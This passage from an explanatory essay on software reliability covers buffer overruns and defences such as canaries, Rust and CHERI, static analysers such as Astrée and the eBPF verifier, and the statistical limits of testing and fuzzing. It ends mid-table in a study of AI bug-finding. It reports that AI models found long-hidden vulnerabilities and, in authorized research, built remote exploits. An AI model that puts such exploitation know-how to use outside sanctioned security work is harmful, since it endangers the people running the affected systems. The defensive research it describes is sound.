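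Google's AI tools found this overrun in May 2026, and an Anthropic model found it independently in September by reading the code. Attackers with comparable models could presumably have found it too. The affected part of EDK II had been without a designated maintainer since 2023. A fix exists, but each manufacturer has to build it into new firmware for each model of computer. The fix could take months to reach machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

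### Making an overrun harder to exploit

Since nobody can replace all this code quickly, operating systems and compilers add defences that make overruns less useful to attackers. Three of these defences are standard, and they slow programs very little.

A stack canary is a secret random number that the compiler places between a function's local arrays and its return address. Just before the function returns, it compares the number with a saved copy and stops the program if they differ. An overrun that runs from an array into the return address has to overwrite the canary on the way. (Canaries would not have stopped Wilhelmina, because there is none between `name` and `is_admin`.)

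Address randomization puts a program's code and data in a different place each time it starts, so that an attacker doesn't know which return address to write. A second error that lets the attacker read an address from memory removes much of this protection. The processor does not run instructions from non-executable memory. This prevents attackers from sending in their own code as data and jumping to it, but they can still jump to the program's existing code.

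These defences also have gaps. Carlini and colleagues describe an overrun that had been in the core of the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. The code checked the length of incoming data but allowed 400 bytes when the array had room for only 96. Mythos Preview found the error and took full control of a test machine over the network, with no human help after the first instruction. FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions with arrays of characters. This array held integers, so its function had no canary, though someone reading the source code might have assumed it did. FreeBSD also didn't randomize the address of its core.

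The same researchers had less success against Linux. The model found out-of-bounds writes that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of defence prevented it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. In nearly a dozen cases, it did gain full control of a machine by starting from an ordinary user account on that machine and combining two to four vulnerabilities.

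Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences that only make an attack tedious will weaken, because a model can do tedious work at scale, while "hard barriers" will stay useful. They count address randomization as a hard barrier, which is a little surprising because some of their own Linux attacks got around it by using a second vulnerability to read addresses.

### Preventing the overrun itself

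To prevent an overrun, a program needs the array's length, which C leaves out. In Rust, a systems programming language that competes with C++, a reference to part of an array usually carries both an address and a length. If a program tries to use the ninth element of an eight-element array, Rust either refuses to compile it or makes it "panic" at that point, stopping in a controlled way before it touches the memory. The compiler omits checks that it can prove unnecessary, such as those in a loop that goes through an array from start to end. It also rejects code that might use memory after giving it back.

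Adding bounds checks to every pointer in existing C code slows programs considerably. SoftBound, a research tool from 2009, did this by keeping each pointer's bounds in a separate table, and its test programs ran 67% slower on average. Checking only writes reduced the slowdown to 22%, but would have missed Heartbleed. Partial checks can slow programs much less. In 2024 Google reported that it had switched on bounds checks in the standard C++ library across its main services, which slowed them by 0.3% on average. These checks found more than 1,000 bugs, but they don't cover raw pointers. Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* describes Rust's performance as similar to that of C and C++.

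Rewriting costs far more than running the checks. The same page puts memory-unsafe code at over 70% of the Android platform and says that rewriting all of it in Rust "isn't feasible". Android's developers instead use Rust for much of their new code. This reduced vulnerabilities faster than one might expect, because most of them turn up in code that is new or recently changed. (The overruns from 2008 and 2010 are a reminder that "most" leaves plenty.)

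According to Vander Stoep, Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ over the years. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, since it rests on a single error and the Rust code is younger, so there has been less time to find errors in it. But age would have to account for a factor of several thousand to explain the whole difference. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. The developers were largely the same, so for new code the safer language may even have saved work.

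A rewrite can introduce errors of its own, so someone has to show that the new version does the same job. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes doing this for the part of Linux that reads a USB camera's description of itself. That code had an overrun in 2008 and another in 2024, which attackers used to unlock phones. Klaus's team copied out the C code, rewrote it in Rust and fed both versions the same generated inputs. After the team corrected one mistake, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 inputs. The team then put the 2024 error back into both versions. Given the same input, the C version wrote past the end of its array, while the Rust version panicked.

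CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, adds the missing length in hardware. Each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may reach, and the processor checks them at every access. A hidden bit marks each pointer as valid. If a program overwrites part of a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit and the pointer stops working, so an attacker can't forge one with wider limits.

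CHERI's main attraction is that old C code needs few changes. In a 2021 study, the company Capabilities Limited adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software by changing 0.026% of them. However, CHERI requires new processors, and its pointers take up 128 bits instead of 64, which uses more memory and slows down programs that have many pointers. The protection is also coarser than Rust's. To avoid breaking existing programs, the CHERI compiler by default lets a pointer to one part of a record access the whole record, so the overrun that made Wilhelmina an administrator would still work.

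### What memory-safe languages leave

Code that controls hardware has to use raw addresses, so Rust lets programmers mark a block as `unsafe` and use unchecked pointers there. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks. In 2025 an overrun in one of them, in an image decoder called CrabbyAVIF, nearly became Android's first Rust memory vulnerability. Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on most devices anyway, because Android's default memory allocator puts forbidden zones around large allocations, and the overrun would have hit one and crashed the program. Vander Stoep argues that unsafe Rust is still much safer than C, perhaps because most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks and reviewers read those blocks more carefully.

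Cloud providers depend on a similar boundary. They run different customers' programs on one computer and use a virtual machine monitor to keep them apart. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found an unsafe operation in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. The operation let a customer's virtual machine write to memory outside its own. The model could use this to cause a crash but could not build any other working attack.

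Memory-safe programs call C libraries or run on top of them, and an overrun in those libraries can damage the whole program. Even Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, had an overrun in its runtime.

The panic itself can also do harm. In November 2025 a configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that relays a large share of the world's web traffic, outgrew the memory that one of its Rust programs had set aside for it. The program detected this and panicked before anything overran, and many large websites were unreachable for hours. Stopping is usually better than letting an attacker take over, but for the controller of a pump that cools a reactor, it could be as bad as anything an overrun would do.

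Bounds checks also don't catch a wrong answer that stays within bounds. Klaus's two versions of the camera code computed the same wrong frame size. Both multiplied bits per pixel, width and height, then divided by 8. For 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels, the product is 2<sup>32</sup>, one more than the largest value that 32 bits can hold, so it wraps around to 0. The code therefore records the size of a half-gigabyte frame as 0 bytes. This causes no out-of-bounds access, but a camera that sends such a description can make the driver fail.

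Other errors are mistakes in how a program decides what each user may do. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program written in a memory-safe language, that let people bypass the login and become administrators. The top four errors in MITRE's ranking are also unrelated to memory, such as failing to check whether a user has permission.

### Can this one error be eliminated?

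Buffer overruns can be ruled out in a single program. If every part of the program is written in a language that checks array accesses, and the compiler, runtime and hardware work correctly, no input can make it overrun an array. Existing C code can also be proved free of memory errors, as some libraries already have been.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it will overrun. In a checked language, the three-line program from the proof would stop if it reached its faulty last line, so preventing the overrun doesn't require knowing in advance whether it will get there. However, predicting whether the program will ever panic is the same undecidable problem.

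Eliminating overruns everywhere will take much longer, because people must replace or repair old code and then install the new version. AI may speed up the rewriting as much as it has sped up the search, and Klaus's team already used language models at every step. But eliminating overruns would not prevent every failure. The pump controller with the backwards sensor burst pipes without accessing any memory outside its bounds.

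## What can static analysis guarantee, and what must it reject?

Static analysis examines a program's code automatically without running it. It can guarantee that a program is free of a particular kind of error on every possible input. An analyser that can give this guarantee for buffer overruns will also reject some programs that never overrun a buffer. Designers can reduce these mistaken rejections by letting some errors through, or by analysing only programs written in a narrow style.

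### Missed errors and false alarms

An analyser that looks for one kind of error can be wrong in two ways:

| | Analyser warns | Analyser passes the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Program contains the error** | Correct warning | Missed error |
| **Program is free of the error** | False alarm | Correct pass |

An analyser is sound if it never misses an error, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. By the halting argument, no analyser that always finishes can be both. An "unknown" answer doesn't avoid this limit, because whoever decides whether to run the program must treat it as a warning or a pass.

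Either property is easy to get alone. As the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's pointed out, a tool that reports every line as a bug will find all the bugs, and a tool that never reports anything raises no false alarms. The theorem doesn't establish how many mistakes a good analyser must make on the programs people write, and the number varies enormously.

### Ranges instead of values

Many sound analysers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977. The analyser works through the program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. The simplest description is an interval. If a variable is between 2 and 6, adding 10 puts it between 12 and 16, so one calculation covers every case. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, credits Radhia Cousot with the idea of starting from intervals.

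This loop overruns a ten-element array:

```
int a[10];
int i = 0;
while (i <= 10) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyser keeps an interval for `i` at the loop's test. At first `i` is 0, so the interval is [0, 0]. After one pass `i` is 1, so the analyser extends the interval to [0, 1]. The next pass makes it [0, 2], and so on up to [0, 11]. It stops growing there because the loop runs only for values up to 10, and each pass adds 1. Inside the loop, `i` therefore lies in [0, 10]. The array's elements are numbered 0 to 9, so the analyser warns about the line that writes to `a[i]`.

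If the programmer changes the test to `i < 10`, the interval inside the loop becomes [0, 9] and the warning disappears. Since the intervals cover every value `i` can have, the absence of a warning proves that this loop never overruns the array.

### Widening

A loop that counts to a billion would take about a billion rounds of this. The Cousots solved this problem with widening. If a bound is still rising after a few rounds, the analyser raises it to the largest possible integer. In the example, the interval at the test would go from [0, 1] to [0, max]. The test still cuts this down to [0, 10] inside the loop, so the analyser gives the same warning after a few rounds. One more round shrinks the interval at the test back to [0, 11], which the Cousots called narrowing.

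Widening can only make an interval too large, so it never makes the analyser miss an error, but it can cause false alarms. Suppose the loop's test is `i != 10`. The loop is safe because `i` goes up by one each time and stops at 10. But after widening, the interval at the test is [0, max]. A single interval cannot represent that range with 10 removed, so the analyser keeps [0, max] and warns about an overrun that cannot happen.

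One remedy is to move the bound only to the next number on a list of thresholds. If 10 is on the list, the interval becomes [0, 10]. Removing 10 leaves [0, 9] inside the loop, and the false alarm goes away.

### A safe program that intervals reject

Intervals also lose the connections between variables. The following code uses the same array and is safe, because it writes only when `k` is not zero, and then `i` is 5:

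```
if (k == 0) i = 20; else i = 5;
if (k != 0) a[i] = 0;
```

After the first line, the analyser has to combine the two branches into the smallest interval containing both 5 and 20, which is [5, 20]. This interval doesn't record that the value is 20 when `k` is zero, so the test on the second line doesn't change it. The analyser then reports a possible write at an index of up to 20, which is a false alarm.

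The analyser could avoid the alarm by analysing the rest of the program separately for each branch and combining the results later. If `k` is zero, the write never happens, and otherwise the index is 5. But each such test can double the number of cases, so twenty in a row could produce about a million. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes an analyser that treats branches separately only in a few functions that its users select.

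### Astrée and the flight software

That analyser became Astrée, which looks for errors such as array overruns, divisions by zero and arithmetic overflows in control software written in C. The team started from a program that had run for ten years without any such error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. Its 132,000 lines initially produced 1,200 alarms. The team traced samples of these alarms to their causes and added more precise ways of describing the program's variables, such as limits on the sum or difference of two variables. This reduced the alarms to 11, and to 3 for some versions of the program.

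The team's tuning of the tool could not hide a real error. Each new description still had to cover every value that could occur, so an alarm could disappear only if the more precise analysis proved it false.

Someone has to investigate each remaining alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, ruling them out by hand would take several person-years. Later versions of Astrée raised no false alarms on some very large programs. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports this result for two fly-by-wire programs, which turn a pilot's commands into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. The analysis took 1 hour for 70,000 lines and 10.5 hours for 380,000. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) also reports no false alarms for Airbus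 control software of up to a million lines.

When a sound analyser raises no alarms, it has proved that the program contains none of the errors it checks for. In this case, the proof assumes that sensor readings stay within user-supplied ranges and that the program runs no longer than a stated maximum time.

Astrée gets these results on programs that are unusually easy to analyse. It doesn't accept programs that request memory while running or contain functions that call themselves. Aerospace programmers avoid both features, but most desktop software depends on them. Astrée also can't precisely and efficiently analyse most of the C programs it does accept, because its makers built its descriptions around aerospace control code. Blanchet and colleagues point out that, in theory, for any finite set of programs, some choice of descriptions gives full precision, but specialists have to find that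 choice.

### Warnings that programmers will act on

Coverity, which began selling an analyser for ordinary commercial code in 2002, made the opposite choice. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) explains that the tool was deliberately unsound. It tried to find as many errors as possible with few false alarms, and it could skip functions or whole files that were hard to analyse.

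In Coverity's experience, a false alarm rate above 30% easily causes trouble. Programmers begin to ignore the tool, then dismiss its complicated but correct warnings as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% on its established checks, and usually chose fewer false alarms over finding more errors. For many years it didn't report a class of timing errors, because they were harder to explain to users than to find.

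Customers sometimes rejected correct warnings. One programmer dismissed a batch of overrun warnings, claiming that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array, when it only lets the program compute that address. Missed errors are very hard to detect. A mistake in the team's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays, and nobody noticed for more than nine months.

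Facebook's experience with its analyser, Infer, suggests that programmers may ignore an analyser's reports even when few are false alarms. Infer's developers first ran it overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of its findings to programmers, who fixed almost none of them, although the developers thought that fewer than 20% were false. They then had Infer comment on each change during code review. The analysis and its false alarm rate stayed the same, but programmers fixed over 70% of the reported problems. By 2019 they had fixed more than 100,000.

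Tools like these have removed many errors, but a clean report from one of them does not prove that none remain. Infer, for example, checks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Facebook's researchers had given up on proving that a program contains no races. A theorem shows instead that, under certain assumptions, an idealized version of the check never raises a false alarm.

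### The Linux verifier

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier must find all of the errors, because the programs it admits run inside the kernel. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how it works. For each value, the verifier records which bits are known and keeps four intervals, one for each combination of signed or unsigned and 32 or 64 bits. It follows each path through the program separately, so it wouldn't raise the false alarm about `k`. To keep the number of paths manageable, it rejects a program if it hasn't finished checking it after examining a million instructions.

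*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines 72 changes that programmers made to popular eBPF projects because the verifier had rejected safe programs. The most common fix, used in 27 cases, was to split up or simplify a program that was too complex for the verifier's limits. The developers of one caching system had to split it into seven programs, although its design needed only two. Because the researchers searched specifically for such changes, the study can identify kinds of refusal but not how often they occur.

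Whether a verifier rejects a program may depend on details that the programmer never sees. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program that reads a number, adds one and keeps the last bit. The eBPF verifier rejects it if the programmer compiles it without optimization. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

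These refusals can themselves cause harm. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident in which valid networking programs failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. The fault lay in how the verifier handled paths that can never run. On such a path, its descriptions of a value may contradict each other. For example, the known bits may show that the value is 15 while an interval shows that it is at most 10. The contradiction proves that the path can never run, but the verifier had no way to represent "no possible value". Instead, it discarded its bounds and treated the value as if it could be anything, so it sometimes refused a program because of code that would never run. The researchers' repair detects these contradictions and adds about 1.5% overhead to verification on average.

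The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* describes an automatic check of 16 kernel versions that found 27 previously unknown errors in how the verifier tracks values. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, used a different method and found 15 more errors in its logic within a month. Attackers could have exploited two of these 15 to gain extra privileges.

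Researchers have since proved that the verifier's rules for arithmetic and conditional jumps are sound, in kernels up to a test release of version 7.1, but the proof doesn't cover the rest of the verifier. NVD's *CVE-2026-72111 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes an error in the code that handles loading certain values from memory. The verifier should have replaced its old interval for a value with a new one, but it kept only the overlap between the two. If the old interval was [5, 5] and the new one [0, 9], it would treat the value as exactly 5 when it could be anything from 0 to 9. An attacker could use this mismatch to get around the memory checks.

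PREVAIL, a separate eBPF verifier that researchers built on abstract interpretation from the start, had a comparable error. Under some conditions it failed to update a pointer's position after an addition and then accepted out-of-bounds accesses, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53670* (2026). A proof that an analysis method is sound does not rule out bugs in the program that implements it.

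Partly for this reason, Linux no longer relies on the verifier to stop hostile programs. Jia and colleagues note that eBPF's developers have stopped trying to support users without special privileges, and that the checks now serve mainly to catch honest mistakes. On Red Hat's version of Linux, only the administrator can load eBPF programs, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43070*, which describes another verifier bug. The verifier also doesn't check the helper functions that eBPF programs call elsewhere in the kernel.

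### Type checking

Programmers complain about false alarms, yet many of them use a static analyser every day that rejects safe programs. Java's compiler refuses this code because it assigns a piece of text to a variable declared as an integer:

```
int n = 5;
if (n > 10) n = "many";
```

The faulty assignment would never run, so the program would do no harm. But few Java programmers would call the refusal a false alarm, because they know the rule before they start writing and immediately get a message that refers to the line they wrote. The eBPF verifier, by contrast, checks compiled programs against rules that aren't part of the programming language. Jia and colleagues regard this gap as the main cause of the trouble users have with the verifier.

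Their alternative, Rex, drops the verifier and requires kernel extensions to be written in Rust without `unsafe` blocks. The compiler checks types and most of the rules about memory. Rex leaves properties that are hard to establish in advance to run-time checks, such as a timer that stops a program that takes too long. Typed languages likewise use run-time bounds checks to avoid rejecting too many programs. But Rex makes the kernel's safety depend on the Rust compiler, a much larger program than the verifier.

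Habit and compulsion probably matter too. *Simple and Precise Static Analysis* observes that developers elsewhere are often reluctant to adopt verification tools, whereas eBPF developers already accept that every program must pass one before it can run.

### Help from language models

Language models are good at the kind of judgment needed to spot false alarms, such as noticing that `k` and `i` are connected. BugLens, a research tool from 2025, uses a model to discard warnings that look false from a conventional analyser's output on the Linux kernel. This raised the share of real errors among the remaining warnings from about 10% to 72%.

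Discarding warnings this way gives up soundness, because the model may dismiss a real error. That is worthwhile for a tool like Coverity's, which was already unsound, but zero alarms from Astrée would no longer prove anything. Using the model only to sort the alarms, with the likeliest errors first, would preserve soundness, but people would still have to go through the whole list.

Models can help without this loss by proposing loop invariants, like the statement about the running total in the factorial proof, for a simple checker to confirm. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot get an unsafe program accepted. For the loop with the test `i != 10`, a model might propose that `i` is never negative and never exceeds 10. This is true at the start, when `i` is 0. Inside the loop, `i` is at most 10 and not equal to 10, so it is at most 9 and the write is safe. Adding 1 then gives at most 10, so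 the invariant still holds. If the model had proposed that `i` never exceeds 9, the check would have failed when `i` went from 9 to 10.

Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed this division of labour for the Linux verifier, with a conventional theorem prover in place of a language model. When the verifier is about to refuse a program, it sends out a statement that, if proved, would let it accept the program. An untrusted solver of more than 500,000 lines of code looks for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel verifies each step. The verifier then accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes, and the checker verified them in about three seconds. Hamza and Zavalia (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, also search for proofs outside the kernel,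 so that only a proof checker has to be trusted.

A language model could take the solver's place without weakening the guarantee, as long as the checker is sound. Soundness matters more when a model can make thousands of attempts. Researchers already have models translate eBPF programs from C to Rust and revise them until the compiler and the verifier accept them. This process might eventually come across a mistake in the verifier, even if nobody intends it to. The same researchers also found ten open-source eBPF programs that pass the verifier and still leak information about earlier events on the machine. The verifier doesn't check for such leaks, so accepting these programs was not a mistake.

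## How much safety can testing establish?

Testing can show that a program rarely fails under conditions like those of the tests, but for most programs it cannot show that they never fail. Edsger Dijkstra said around 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. His claim is slightly too strong, because testing every possible input can rule bugs out. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all takes about four seconds.

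Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 585 years at that speed, and testing every pair of 64-bit numbers, with 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. So testers try a sample, and the question is how much safety a sample without failures can establish.

### The rule of 3/*n*

Suppose a program fails with some unknown probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it has passed them all, a large *p* is implausible, because the program would probably have failed by now. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of *p* that would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

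(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. The true probability may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that.

The same calculation works for hours of operation, as long as the average failure rate is constant. A common target for critical aircraft equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that equipment meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If the machine fails once, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

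The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The official target excluded software faults, which they think is unreasonable when everything else has to meet a numerical target.

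### Life-critical software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the system just meets this requirement, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

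Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. In their analysis, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 190 hours without a failure, the observer can therefore be 95% confident that the program will run for another ten. That is useful for many purposes, but a 50% chance of running for another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

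An observer could start with a more favourable opinion of the system, perhaps because the developers used good methods, but nearly all the confidence in its safety would then have to come from that opinion rather than from testing. If the methods had produced an ultra-reliable system in each of ten earlier projects, and nothing else were known, the paper's formula would put the chance of success in the eleventh at 11/12. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

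Fixing each bug that the tests reveal doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the ten-hour flight after 23 fixes, but testers would need hundreds of thousands of years to find the last of those bugs. Testers first find the bugs that show up most often. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the fix don't fully count as evidence that the repaired program is reliable.

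### Replies to the argument

The argument has less force for systems that rarely have to act. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so the relevant measure is how often it fails when called upon. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Any further safety the plant needs has to come from separate mechanisms.

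In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Standards differ on quantifying reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of systems, while noting that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

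In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after twenty years. They said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and that faster computers had made much longer tests practical. For example, 10,000 computers, each running a simulated system at 100 times its normal speed, would complete three billion hours of operation in about four months.

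But then other doubts matter more than the length of the test. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator misrepresents the aircraft, or that the software judging the results misses failures, the test alone can't justify more than 99.9% confidence, however long it runs. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier one.

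### Rare inputs and attackers

All these numbers are valid only if the tests resemble real use. If the pump controller passes a million tests without a failure, all with its sensor fitted correctly, the bound of three in a million on its failure rate doesn't cover a sensor fitted backwards.

An attacker violates this assumption on purpose. A program might take one 64-bit number and overrun a buffer for exactly one value. A tester who tries a billion random values a second for a year has about a 0.2% chance of hitting that value. If the tester misses it, the 3/*n* bound is about one in 10<sup>16</sup>. That bound is correct for random inputs, which are even less likely than that to cause the overrun, but an attacker who has read the code will send the bad value first.

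### A billion copies

Rare errors also add up when many people use the same program. Paul McKenney, a Linux developer, gives an example in the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017). In 2013 there were more than a billion copies of the Linux kernel. A bug that appears once in a million years on an average machine would have appeared about three times a day somewhere in the world. Running the kernel on 1,000 test machines for a year would have had about a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

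On the other hand, a billion machines accumulate three billion hours of use in three hours, so wide use is itself an enormous test. But the failures appear after people already depend on the software, and somebody has to notice each one and trace it to its cause. In an analysis of about 125,000 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, the investment firm Pebblebed found that the bugs had been there for 2.1 years on average, and the oldest, a buffer overrun, for 20.7 years. These figures exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

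### Does redundancy help?

Hardware engineers often build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by running several copies of a part and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Identical copies of a program don't protect against bugs, because they all fail on the same inputs. Some designers therefore have separate teams write different versions from the same specification.

This works very well if the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. Two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a second would have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Each version would need only about three million trials without a failure to support the one-in-a-million figure.

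In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and ran them all on the same million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. If the failures were independent, two or more versions should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Other researchers' experiments confirmed that such failures aren't independent.

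One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million, but the pair actually fails together on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. Mistakes in the shared specification are even worse, since every version of the pump controller that correctly follows it would burst the same pipe.

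Voting still makes failures rarer, but testing can't establish how much rarer at the level of reliability aircraft need. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might then assume the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* that the benefits of using separate versions remain controversial. They treat separate versions as a way to reduce risk when nobody knows how reliable a single version will be.

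A better way to use two programs may be to pair a complex one with one simple enough that it might contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to work on this approach in 2011. If the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands, and the simple one has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing any fault, multiplying these numbers gives at most one joint failure in ten million demands. This multiplication doesn't assume that two faulty programs fail independently. But the one-in-1,000 figure requires evidence that the simple program has no faults, and ordinary testing provides little of that.

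### Fuzzing

Fuzzing looks for any input that makes a program fail, rather than estimating how often the program fails in normal use, so it is much better suited to defending against attackers. A simple fuzzer generates random inputs, but most programs reject random data almost immediately, so the code after those first checks rarely runs.

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with sample inputs, makes small random changes to them, and records which parts of the program each input reaches. If a changed input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

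Suppose a program has a bug that appears only if the input starts with "FUZZ", and the program checks the letters one at a time. A blind search would need about four billion tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that starts with "F", then one that starts with "FU", and so on, so it needs only a few thousand tries. But if the program compares all four letters in one step, a partial match runs no new code, and this simple method can't detect it. The old FFmpeg bug was hard to fuzz for a similar reason, because a video with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as one with ten.

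In 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. But a project can still contain serious bugs after years of fuzzing. According to Anthropic, some of the vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found were in projects that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours of processor time. The model read the code and looked, for example, for places similar to those where programmers had already fixed a bug.

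### Noticing a wrong answer

A tester needs a way to decide whether each result is right, which researchers call an oracle. This is easy when the program crashes, but overruns often don't cause a crash, so fuzzers usually run the program with extra memory checks. AddressSanitizer, a common tool, puts forbidden zones around each block of memory. By default it puts none between the fields of a record, so it would miss the overrun that made Wilhelmina an administrator.

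Many bugs break no rule that applies to all programs. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A general-purpose fuzzer doesn't check program-specific rules. According to lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, most bugs in most programs don't cause a crash.

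A generic fuzzer missed a bug in a text-search library for Rust because the bug didn't cause a crash. When asked to search "zabb" for either any character followed by "abb", or the letter "b" alone, the library returned "b" instead of "zabb". In *Finding Bugs*, the programmer matklad (2026) recommends writing a second version of an algorithm that is slow but simple, and comparing the answers. Using a purpose-built fuzzer, he found this bug and another one in the same version of the library. He admits this is only weak evidence for the method, because he knew which bug he was looking for.

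Two versions can also share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs and Klaus's two versions of the camera code did. A test can instead check a general property of the answer. For instance, it can square the output of a square-root routine and compare the result with the input, so nobody has to work out the correct square root beforehand. In 2025 Anthropic described an AI agent that infers such properties from a program's comments, documentation and function names, then writes tests for them. If the documentation is wrong, though, the agent may test for the wrong property.

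### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published in December, compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that violate a program's own rules. Pogorelec (2026) describes the design in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers collected 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in an image library and four in two compression libraries. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code without the repair and ran each method three times per bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if at least one input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions.

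In one set of trials the model had to work out from the code which rule the program should obey. In the other, the researchers told it the rule.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
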